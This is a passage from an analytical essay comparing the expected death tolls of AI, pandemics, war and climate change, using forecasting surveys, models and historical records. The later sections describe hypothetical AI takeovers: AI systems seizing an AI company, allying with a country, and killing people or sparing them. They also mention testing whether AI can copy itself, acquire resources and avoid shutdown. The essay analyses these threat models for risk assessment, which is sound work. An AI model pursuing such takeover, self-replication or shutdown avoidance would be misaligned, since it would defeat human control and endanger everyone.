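| Superintelligent AI | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| All nuclear wars | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 2 | 10 | 12 |

AI ranks third by expected deaths, although it ranked seventh in the survey for a million deaths and joint first for extinction. War ranks above AI because its higher probability of causing a billion deaths more than offsets its extinction probability being one percentage point lower. The top three stay in the same order when the calculation uses the world's actual population in 2008, about 6.7 billion.

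Using the lowest toll in each band favours AI over the other hazards. AI's median forecasts for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%, so the calculation gives it no chance of killing a billion people and leaving survivors. Assuming a higher toll for such disasters would therefore raise the other hazards' totals but leave AI's at 400 million expected deaths. An engineered pandemic would match AI if these disasters killed 3 billion people on average, and nuclear war would match it at about 3.6 billion. Nuclear war's total could rise the most. If wars in the lowest band killed 50 million people on average, instead of the assumed 1 million, they would add another 33 million expected deaths.

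According to another reading of the survey, wars that leave survivors account for the largest single block of expected deaths, ahead of extinction from any cause. In the table, those wars account for 260 million expected deaths, well short of the 400 million from extinction caused by AI. They would rank first only if wars that kill at least a billion people, but not everyone, killed more than about 1.5 billion on average. That is possible, especially since the category includes nuclear wars. Because it includes them, the 581 million cannot be attributed to conventional war alone.

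### An estimate for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP results from May and June 2026 include forecasts of AI catastrophe but not of extinction, so the share of catastrophes that end in extinction has to come from another source. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress and a 2% chance under slow progress. If 18% of AI catastrophes end in extinction, as the XPT superforecasters' medians imply, and the rest kill 10% of people, those chances translate to about 210 million and 42 million expected deaths, respectively.

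All causes other than AI together had roughly a 5% chance of producing a catastrophe in either scenario. To match AI's expected deaths, those catastrophes, including any that ended in extinction, would have to kill an average of 52% of humanity under rapid progress, but only 11% under slow progress. If progress is slow, AI would therefore probably account for fewer expected deaths than all other causes combined, although it could still be the largest single hazard.

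### Why medians are the wrong input

The totals above use medians because that is what the surveys published, but expected deaths should be calculated from means. Suppose nine forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths. The mean is 2.09%, or 167 million, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth forecaster. If all ten put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.5%, expected deaths would be 40 million on either measure, so nuclear weapons would rank above AI using medians but below it using means.

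Someone who thinks that one of the ten forecasters is correct, but has no idea which, should use the mean. Each forecast then gets a one-in-ten weight, so the expected deaths are the average of the ten forecasters' totals. A median ignores how far the highest forecasts lie above the middle.

Medians also can't be reliably added or subtracted. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural disasters sum to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Some of the difference could be risk from causes that had no question of their own, but the sum would probably fall short even if there were no such causes. The formula has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it subtracts the median for *e* from the median for *c*, and the two may come from different people.

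The XPT's individual forecasts are public, and they show how much the choice of average matters. The next table covers superforecasters and experts together. It converts each person's forecast for 2100 into a yearly rate and leaves out forecasts of exactly zero (seven for AI and ten for nuclear weapons).

| Average | AI extinction, per year | Nuclear extinction, per year | AI divided by nuclear |
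|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10 |
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

Using the mean forecast instead of the median multiplies the extinction risk from AI by 9 and from nuclear weapons by 16. AI's lead shrinks as a ratio but grows in expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the medians imply about 1 million expected deaths a year from extinction caused by AI and 0.1 million from extinction caused by nuclear weapons, while the means imply about 9.6 million and 1.7 million. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear weapons and pathogens, which is part of why both risks are higher on the means.

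A handful of people have a great deal of influence on these means. The highest AI forecast was equivalent to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100, and that one participant supplies about a sixth of the mean for AI. The highest nuclear forecast, equivalent to 50%, supplies more than a quarter of the nuclear mean. (Converting to yearly rates gives very high forecasts some extra weight, so the effect on a mean of the original forecasts would be smaller.)

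Other surveys of AI risk have the same long tail. The essay *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI experts. For the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When the question named a failure to control AI as the cause, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so at least some of these answers reflect the questions' wording more than the respondents' beliefs. These figures also cannot go into the formula because they include disempowerment, which people might survive.

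There is also good reason to distrust means. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that random error raises the mean of very small probabilities because the scale stops at zero. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and two forecasters are each wrong by a factor of ten, one estimating 1% and the other 0.01%. Their mean is about 0.5%, five times the true chance. The median doesn't have this upward bias, and arguably neither does the geometric mean of the odds.

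The highest AI forecasts may reflect bias as well as random error. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. If so, the mean is influenced most by the least reliable forecasts. But extreme forecasts can be right, and the median would barely reflect those of a well-informed minority.

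Accuracy on questions with known answers is only limited help in choosing between medians and means. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the XPT's short-range forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. That is a reason to combine forecasts, but the finding doesn't compare medians with means.

No mean for catastrophe was published with these means for extinction, so the full formula cannot be applied. We can still calculate how much more likely a nuclear catastrophe would have to be than an AI one for the two hazards to tie in expected deaths. AI's mean extinction risk is higher by about 0.1 percentage points a year. If catastrophes with survivors kill 20% of people, the gap would have to be 0.5 points a year, nearly five times the whole rate implied by the nuclear specialists' median. If they kill 50%, it would have to be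 0.2 points, about twice that rate. Neither gap can be ruled out, because means for nuclear catastrophe would also be higher than medians, but the near tie in the superforecasters' medians probably understates AI's position in a ranking by means.

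## How much do slow and smaller disasters add to the death toll?

The expected deaths calculated from the XPT cover only disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population, that means an average of over 160 million deaths a year, compared with roughly 60 million a year from all causes now. Modern disasters have been far smaller. *Global health 2050*, a report by the Commission on Investing in Health, estimates that about 26 million more people than normal died during the COVID-19 emergency, from January 2020 to May 2023. COVID-19 would have needed to kill about 30 times as many people to reach the threshold. The 1918 influenza also fell short, and the two world wars together killed about 4% of humanity, assuming 80 million deaths and a world population of 2 billion.

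The tournament had no question about a climate catastrophe. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that published *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes the organisers' explanation. Experts had advised them that the effects of climate change would be "too slow-moving" to kill a tenth of humanity in five years, and climate experts in pilot interviews thought extinction extremely unlikely. Under this definition, a hazard that killed 10 million people a year for a century would not count as a catastrophe. It would kill a billion people in all, but only 50 million in any five years, a sixteenth of the threshold.

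Estimates of the missing deaths have to come from other sources, some based on records, some on models and some on little more than guesswork. The totals below cover 75 years, roughly the rest of the century, unless another period is given.

### Pandemics

The most detailed figures for pandemics come from *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, in which Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated the coming year 100,000 times, with realistic travel patterns, medical care and countermeasures. In most simulations hardly anyone dies, but on average respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year, about 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from new coronaviruses. Ebola and similar fevers add only 26,000.

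Over 75 years, 2.5 million deaths a year add up to about 190 million. If catastrophes short of extinction kill 10% of people, that is more than four times the 44 million expected deaths from AI implied by the XPT superforecasters' medians. The next table breaks down the pandemic average by event size.

| Deaths in the pandemic | Average deaths per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 million | 77,000 | 3% |
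| 8 to 50 million | 720,000 | 29% |
| 50 to 100 million | 560,000 | 23% |
| 100 to 200 million | 670,000 | 27% |
| Over 200 million | 450,000 | 18% |

At least 82% of these deaths come from pandemics too small to count in the XPT. The true share is probably higher, because the pandemics in the last row kill 330 million people on average, well under half the threshold.

The model may overstate the danger. It gives a 4.2% chance each year of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, but only two such pandemics have occurred since 1918, a rate of just under 2% a year. The gap is wider for larger pandemics. The model's 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, compounds to about 45% over 75 years. The XPT medians were about 4% for superforecasters and 8% for biorisk experts, and *The Extinction Tournament* puts the chance at about 20%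 from the historical record alone.

Comparing this model with the superforecasters' AI forecast therefore means using a pessimistic source for pandemics and an optimistic one for AI. A more cautious calculation that leaves out every pandemic killing more than 50 million people still gives about 60 million deaths over 75 years. An earlier model in *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) put expected deaths from pandemic influenza alone at 720,000 a year, or 54 million over the same period.

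The 2.5 million estimate may also be too low. Madhav and co-authors call it a lower bound because it leaves out bioterrorism, laboratory accidents, HIV and any deaths from a new disease after it becomes permanent. They also hold the risk constant, although they think it is rising as people come into more contact with wild animals. Better vaccines could lower the risk.

### Climate change

The most widely quoted figure for climate change is also modelled. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Climate change* (2023) projects about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, or about 5 million over the two decades. *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change*, the study behind the figure, attributes 95,000 of the annual deaths to childhood undernutrition, 60,000 to malaria, 48,000 to diarrhoea and 38,000 to heat among elderly people. It assumes that economies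 keep growing and health care keeps improving. WHO calls the projection conservative and says the effects of drought and migration are hard to model.

Newer studies concentrate on temperature. Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026), in *Human Health*, project that in 2050 a warmer climate will kill about 391,000 people a year in poorer countries and 39,000 in richer ones. They assume that people protect themselves better as they grow richer, for example by buying air conditioning. Without that income growth, the worldwide death rate would rise by 10.7 per 100,000 people instead of 1.4. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with the projected total of 430,000 deaths a year, because in a population of 9.7 billion it amounts to only about 136,000.

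*Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* gives a modelled estimate of 546,000 heat-related deaths a year, including deaths that would have happened without global warming. WHO cites research attributing 37% of heat-related deaths to human-caused climate change. Multiplying the two figures gives about 200,000 heat-related deaths a year from climate change.

Deaths rise much faster later in the century if warming continues. *Global health 2050* compares several studies of temperature and mortality, which project 1.1 to 1.7 million additional deaths a year by 2100 with about 2.5°C of warming, and 2.4 to 7.3 million with about 4.3°C. Even 7.3 million a year would total 36.5 million over five years, less than a twentieth of the XPT's threshold.

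*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler 2021) gives a central estimate of 83 million deaths from warming between 2020 and 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. Current policies would lead to about 3°C, according to the projections that Grover-Kopec and co-authors use, so the total on Bressler's model should fall between the two. The 9 million looks low compared with the other studies, because 1.1 million deaths a year would add up to that total in about eight years.

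These models omit the wars, famines and mass migration that warming might cause. Parncutt (2019) tries to include such indirect effects in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, and estimates that 2°C of warming would cause roughly a billion early deaths over one to two centuries, with a likely range of 300 million to 3 billion. This order-of-magnitude guess is far above the modelled figures. In *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change*, almost all the superforecasters reject extinction from climate change, but some see a chance of billions of deaths.

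### War

Deaths in past wars are recorded, but the yearly average depends heavily on which years it covers. A Samotsvety forecaster put deaths in the Ukraine war at about 200,000 over two years. If wars killed people at that rate, 100,000 a year, the total over 75 years would be 7.5 million. The world wars killed 80 million people, which averages 0.7 million a year over the 112 years from 1914 to 2025, or 54 million over 75 years. If future wars killed the same share of a larger population, the total would be about 210 million.

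The long peace between great powers since 1945 is weak evidence for the lowest figure. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so the average over any period without one is too low. Samotsvety's estimate of a 12% chance of a third world war within ten years would, if that chance stayed constant, imply 0.9 such wars over 75 years, or 72 million expected deaths at 80 million per war.

On Steinhardt's curve for past disasters, frequency is inversely proportional to deaths. If that pattern holds, disasters that kill 1% to 10% of humanity, which fall below the XPT's threshold, would add as many expected deaths as those that kill 10% to 100%. Disasters that kill 2% to 4% are half as frequent as those that kill 1% to 2%, but kill twice as many people each time, so both groups add the same number of expected deaths. The same is true of every further doubling, and the ranges from 1% to 10%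 and from 10% to 100% each span just over three doublings.

If two disasters a century kill at least 1% of people, those that kill between 1% and 10% account for about 280 million expected deaths over 75 years. Many of the disasters used for this estimate happened before modern medicine and farming, so the total may be too high for this century.

### Why AI has no comparable series

People have died in crashes of cars under automated control, but nobody has a yearly worldwide count of deaths from AI to compare with the records for war and disease. Officials record the crash deaths as road accidents. They would count someone killed by an AI-guided weapon among the war dead, and would attribute a patient's death after a faulty AI diagnosis to the disease. Deciding whether AI was responsible also requires estimating what a human driver, soldier or doctor would have done instead.

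Forecasts are of little help in estimating how many people these disasters would kill. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members when an AI-driven event might kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, which suggests that none had yet done so. Their answers don't indicate how many people would die. Samotsvety gave a 10% chance that AI would kill at least a million people in some year of the next decade. If that chance stays the same in later decades and each event kills exactly a million people, the expected toll over 75 years is only 0.75 million.

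Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the uncounted deaths from smaller AI disasters would have to be 1.9 million a year for AI to match the 190 million deaths from the pandemic model. The domain experts' forecasts imply 312 million deaths from AI catastrophes alone, which already exceeds the pandemic figure.

### Gross and net deaths

AI may also save lives, which the totals for AI so far leave out, whereas the climate figures include lives saved. Grover-Kopec and co-authors count the deaths that hotter summers cause and subtract those that milder winters prevent. They project that the death rate will rise by 68 per 100,000 people in Niger and fall by more than 70 in Scandinavia. Estimates of excess deaths from COVID-19 are also net figures, because deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as those from influenza or traffic accidents, lower the total.

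LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, allows a partial net count for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If that gap grew steadily from 2030 to 2050 and then stayed constant until 2100, rapid progress would prevent about 70 million deaths compared with slow progress.

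Rapid progress also raises the risk of catastrophe. The earlier calculation from LEAP's ninth wave gave about 210 million expected deaths from AI catastrophes under rapid progress and 42 million under slow progress, a difference of 168 million. Subtracting the 70 million lives saved leaves about 100 million additional deaths, or 1.3 million a year. That is only about 2% of deaths worldwide, so a modest improvement in treating heart disease and cancer could reverse the result. The experts expect wider gains, with a median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress.

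These gains are uncertain. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term against the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high. Others thought AI might reduce the poverty itself. The comparison also counts all deaths equally, even though saving a child from malaria may add 60 years of life, while postponing a death at 85 may add only a few. Counting years of life would be fairer, but the surveys do not provide the necessary ages.

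Subtracting the lives AI saves from the deaths it causes could move it far down the list. With 70 million lives saved and the superforecasters' 44 million expected deaths, AI's total would be negative. Nuclear war has no such offset. If nuclear weapons save lives by deterring conventional wars, as some people argue, that benefit would come from owning the weapons rather than from fighting a war with them.

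There are still good reasons to count harms separately from benefits. A list of hazards helps people decide what to prevent, and they may be able to prevent an AI catastrophe without giving up new medicines. Safety officials count all road deaths even though ambulances also use the roads. The people saved and the people killed would often be different, too, and curing one person does not compensate another. Benefits would also have to be subtracted for every hazard. The fossil fuels that warm the climate have powered hospitals and farms, so a net figure for AI is not comparable to a climate change figure that leaves those benefits out. Net deaths are more useful for deciding how fast to develop AI, because that decision affects both the benefits and the risks.

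### The order when every death counts

The table gives gross expected deaths in millions. The first column uses the XPT superforecasters' medians and an assumed death toll of 10% of humanity for any catastrophe short of extinction.

| Hazard | Global catastrophes only | Disasters of every size | Main basis for the added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, natural and engineered | 15 | 61 to 195 | Models |
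| War, including nuclear war | 37 | 45 to 250 | Historical records |
| Climate change | No forecast | 9 to 83 | Model of temperature alone |
| AI | 44 | 44 plus an unknown number | None |

The pandemic range runs from the 2017 influenza model's estimate to the newer simulation's, with the superforecasters' 7 million deaths from engineered pathogens added to each. The war range adds the superforecasters' 37 million deaths from nuclear weapons to the lowest and highest totals from past wars. This may count some deaths twice, since a future world war could be nuclear.

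Pandemics rise the most, from well behind AI to clearly ahead of it. War moves from slightly behind AI to level with it or far ahead. Climate change joins the list, with a total that could be above or below AI's, depending mainly on how much the world warms. AI falls from first place to third or fourth unless its smaller disasters are very deadly. But if the domain experts' figure of 312 million is used for AI, it stays first even against the top of every range in the table.

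## Which disasters short of extinction could do permanent harm?

Some disasters could leave survivors permanently worse off, a harm that expected deaths don't measure. Counting it can move AI up or down the list. Including AI takeovers that most people survive raises AI's rank. But survivors of a nuclear war, a pandemic or a climate shock could also never rebuild, or could rebuild with much worse institutions, and counting those outcomes raises the rank of the other hazards.

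### Sceptics and concerned forecasters in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to the XPT in which 22 people spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

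The project's report, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts as unrecoverable if it begins before 2100 and, for at least a million years, keeps the world's economic output below $1 trillion a year or its population below 1 million. (World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion.)

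By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so these medians do not represent forecasters in general. The more useful result is that the gap between the groups shrank when the question covered outcomes with more survivors.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned divided by sceptics |
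|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of several severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The question about 60% of people dying tested whether the two groups disagreed only about the survival of a few people in remote places. The sceptics thought the death of 60% of people was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, but the two groups' estimates still differed widely.

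The "severe outcomes" were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The sceptics' 7.6% forecast is more than 60 times their forecast for existential catastrophe. Much of the 7.6% seems to come from lower well-being, since their median forecast for a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI was 4%, twice the concerned group's. A death count would not include that harm. But the fall in well-being might be temporary, so the 7.6% is not a forecast of permanent harm.

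Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive, with median forecasts close to a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics expected people to remain necessary for some important tasks and robots to develop more slowly than software. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

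Eight weeks of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best question they found was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that change would come from the concerned group worrying less if testers found no such abilities.

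### Takeovers that the definition leaves out

Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI. In a typical takeover, he expects the economy to grow enormously and the AI systems in charge to keep some people alive. Output would stay far above $1 trillion and the population could stay above 1 million, so the takeover would not meet the definition, even if people never regained control.

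Greenblatt gave several examples. In one, AI systems take over violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and give the survivors a tiny fraction of the resources the AIs control. In another, AI systems gain control of an AI company and form a partnership with a powerful country. At first they avoid killing people because it would offend their human allies, and later they are so powerful that they don't need to kill anyone. Nobody has to die in the second case, so it might not add to the number of deaths expected from AI.

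The concerned group evidently pictured takeovers differently. If their 20% were only a quarter of the risk, the total would be 80%, and the highest individual forecast, 55%, would imply a total above 100%. Greenblatt's objection could more plausibly apply to the sceptics' figure, but multiplying that by four gives 0.48%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's broader one, but they struggled to find a workable test for an "unrecoverable dystopia". They did ask when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". These dates are not forecasts of permanent disempowerment, because people might choose to rely on AI advisers,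 and some participants did not think the change would necessarily be bad.

Greenblatt suggested a different test: whether the AI systems in control have the power to easily kill or torture people. This test would identify a loss of control even if nobody had died. It would need another condition to exclude AI systems that people had willingly chosen as successors and would not regret choosing.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

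In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems with goals of their own seized nearly all power, an average of about half of the people alive would die. The chance of extinction would be about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, an average of about 35% of people would die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed.

The largest source of deaths in this estimate is industrial growth. AI systems that did not care about people might build so many factories and power plants that the Earth became uninhabitable. But Greenblatt thinks protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use. Even a very weak wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough for them to do so.

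He puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a weak wish to spare people at about 85%. That wish could come from training, or from a hope of trading with others who care about humans, perhaps including aliens. He also sees about a 20% chance that a weak wish would not be enough, perhaps because competing AI systems could not risk any delay, or because none of them acted on such a low priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that people would be spared (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After some adjustments, he estimates that industrial growth has a 15% chance of causing extinction.

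If industrial growth did not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average. An AI with only a slight advantage might kill more people than a much stronger one, because it would have more trouble securing power without violence. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to how completely people have lost control.

These figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative. One reader of the notes saw at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AI systems would care about people even a little. On that view, industrial growth would kill everyone in most takeovers. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives another argument for expecting extinction: an AI would have little reason to leave clever enemies alive. A commenter replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the probability was nearer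 50% than 99%.

Levin also expects more deaths than Greenblatt does, estimating that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He puts the overall chance that AI kills everyone, or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, at 29%, and the chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people at only 8%. By Levin's estimates, a count of extinctions and near extinctions includes most of the risk from takeover, but by Greenblatt's, a count of extinctions alone misses three-quarters of it.

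The XPT superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If all of that risk came from takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, the chance of a takeover would be 1.52%, including a 1.14% chance that people would survive but lose control. Many of the takeovers that people survived might not count toward the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, since an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity.

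### Would the survivors of a collapse die out?

The other hazards could also do permanent harm without killing everyone at first. The survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic might gradually die out after the systems that supply food, water and power failed. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers three cases and argues that this would rarely happen.

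| Share of people killed | Other damage | Survivors | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure and temporary cooling | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the survivors could live for a year or more on stored food and other supplies while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. At least 50 million people, and probably more, already know how to grow food and would still have the means to do it.

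A few hundred survivors could be enough to repopulate the world. Rodriguez puts the minimum at between 100 and 1,000, and notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only if the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

Survivors would also be spread over many places. Suppose a disaster leaves 8 million people in 800 separate groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it rises to 45%. Both figures assume that the groups' fates are independent of one another. A nuclear winter or a new disease could affect many groups at once, which would make extinction more likely.

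History gives some reason to doubt that survivors of a disaster could feed themselves. Rodriguez describes European expeditions that starved in places where local people lived well. Everyone on the Franklin expedition, more than 100 people, died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Modern city dwellers might do no better, although subsistence farmers probably would.

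Rodriguez's argument concerns extinction soon after a collapse. It does not show that survivors would rebuild an industrial society, and it leaves out centuries of stagnation, a second disaster and permanent dictatorship. There is little research on recovery. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their own country probably no longer exists.

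### The indirect danger of nuclear war

A disaster can also do permanent harm by making another disaster more likely. Ord calls anything that does this an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the standard example, a war between great powers. Such a war might not destroy humanity's future, but it could push countries to develop more dangerous weapons and make them less able to deal with other threats.

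The size of the effect depends on how likely the war is and how much it raises the remaining risk. Suppose that existential risk over a century is 10% without a great-power war and 12% with one, and that the war has a 20% chance of happening. The war then adds 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 percentage points, slightly more than the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI. (All three inputs are invented.)

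The researcher Carl Shulman has long argued that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and thinks most of its long-term danger comes from its effects on the surviving world. A war that destroyed much of Russia and the NATO countries could end international cooperation and weaken liberal democracy. It could lead governments to release stocks of biological weapons while disrupting defences against them. It could also leave China dominating the world when powerful AI arrived, which Shulman thinks would greatly increase the chance of a permanent totalitarian regime.

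Shulman made these points in reply to Grilo's estimate of a tiny extinction risk from nuclear war. Grilo agreed that indirect effects mattered, and had already written that they would narrow the gap in value between work on nuclear risk and work on AI risk. But he replied that most of AI's existential risk also comes from outcomes other than extinction. An AI disaster that fell short of extinction could change later risks too, and researchers had barely studied how.

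Grilo also doubted that a permanent dictatorship would usually begin with a catastrophe. He cited Metaculus forecasts for 2050 that gave a 19% chance of an AI dystopia and a 3.7% chance of an AI destroying humanity in pursuit of its own goals. People who want to prevent a permanent dictatorship might therefore do better to work on that directly than on preventing nuclear war.

Grilo went further and said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-enabled rule this century were below 1 in 100 million. If the chance of nuclear catastrophe is 4%, that would mean fewer than 1 in 4 million such catastrophes led to this result. Such confidence is hard to defend on a question that Grilo himself says has had little research, and Shulman did not think the danger was remote.

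AI may be a risk factor for other hazards. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even AI well below human ability could intensify an arms race between countries, discourage safety precautions and give governments more power over their citizens through surveillance. A nuclear war that grew out of an AI arms race could therefore count towards the risk from both AI and nuclear weapons.

### How often would recovery have to fail?

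The XPT's forecasts show how much permanent harm nuclear catastrophes would have to do to match AI's extinction risk. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons by 2100 imply a 3.926% chance of a catastrophe with survivors, on top of a 0.074% chance of extinction. If a share *r* of those catastrophes did permanent harm, nuclear weapons would match AI's 0.38% when:

0.074% + 3.926% × *r* = 0.38%

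This gives an *r* of about 8%. If roughly one in 13 nuclear catastrophes with survivors ended in permanent collapse or a permanently terrible regime, nuclear weapons would pose as much existential risk as AI does through extinction alone. The next table repeats the calculation for pathogens and for the domain experts, who gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction.

| Hazard | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
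|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 38% | Impossible |
| Engineered pathogens | 47% | 100% |

On the experts' figures, natural pathogens could not match AI, because their total would be only 0.85% even if every catastrophe they caused did permanent harm. Pathogens also seem less likely than nuclear war to prevent recovery, since a pandemic leaves roads, factories and farmland intact. Nuclear weapons are therefore the hazard most likely to overtake AI on this measure.

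Nobody knows whether 8% is realistic. Many nuclear catastrophes would leave most of humanity alive, and Rodriguez doubts that even the loss of half the population would cause civilisation to collapse everywhere. If a quarter of nuclear catastrophes caused a worldwide collapse, nearly a third of those collapses would have to be permanent to reach 8%. Shulman argues that a war could lead to permanent dictatorship without a worldwide collapse, which would make 8% easier to reach.

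But the comparison so far is biased towards ranking nuclear weapons above AI, because it counts the permanent harm that nuclear weapons could do to survivors and leaves out the permanent harm that AI could do to them. The next table adds some of that harm from AI, using the superforecasters' figures.

| What counts towards AI's risk | AI's risk | Share of nuclear catastrophes with survivors that must do permanent harm |
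|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.38% | 8% |
| Extinction, plus permanent harm from other AI catastrophes at the same rate as nuclear ones | 0.63% | 14% |
| All takeovers, if a quarter end in extinction | 1.52% | 37% |

The last row relies on Greenblatt's guess about takeovers and assumes that AI causes extinction only by taking control. A share of 37% would be hard to reach through failed recovery alone, so nuclear war would have to make permanent dictatorship or some later disaster very likely. AI's first place is therefore fairly secure if most takeovers leave survivors, but much less so if AI's existential risk is little more than its extinction risk.

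Climate change, which the XPT left out, could also do permanent harm. Greaves gives the example of extreme warming that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making humanity die out any sooner.

### What counts as a permanent loss?

All these calculations assume that people can tell which outcomes destroy humanity's long-term potential. Greaves shows that "potential" is hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, hardly any disaster with survivors destroys it. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover is plainly a disaster, but humanity has lost no potential by this definition because the best future is still possible. The same problem would apply to a ruined society with a slight chance of recovery.

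Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity made the best possible choices. Greaves rejects this definition too, because many of the events people worry about count as disasters because nobody expects humanity to choose well afterwards.

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose this future is worth 100 before the dictatorship begins, 5 under the dictatorship and 0 if humanity dies out, and that overthrowing the regime would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value under the dictatorship is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has removed about 94% of the value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whether the cut-off is 50% or 90%, both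 of which she considers reasonable.

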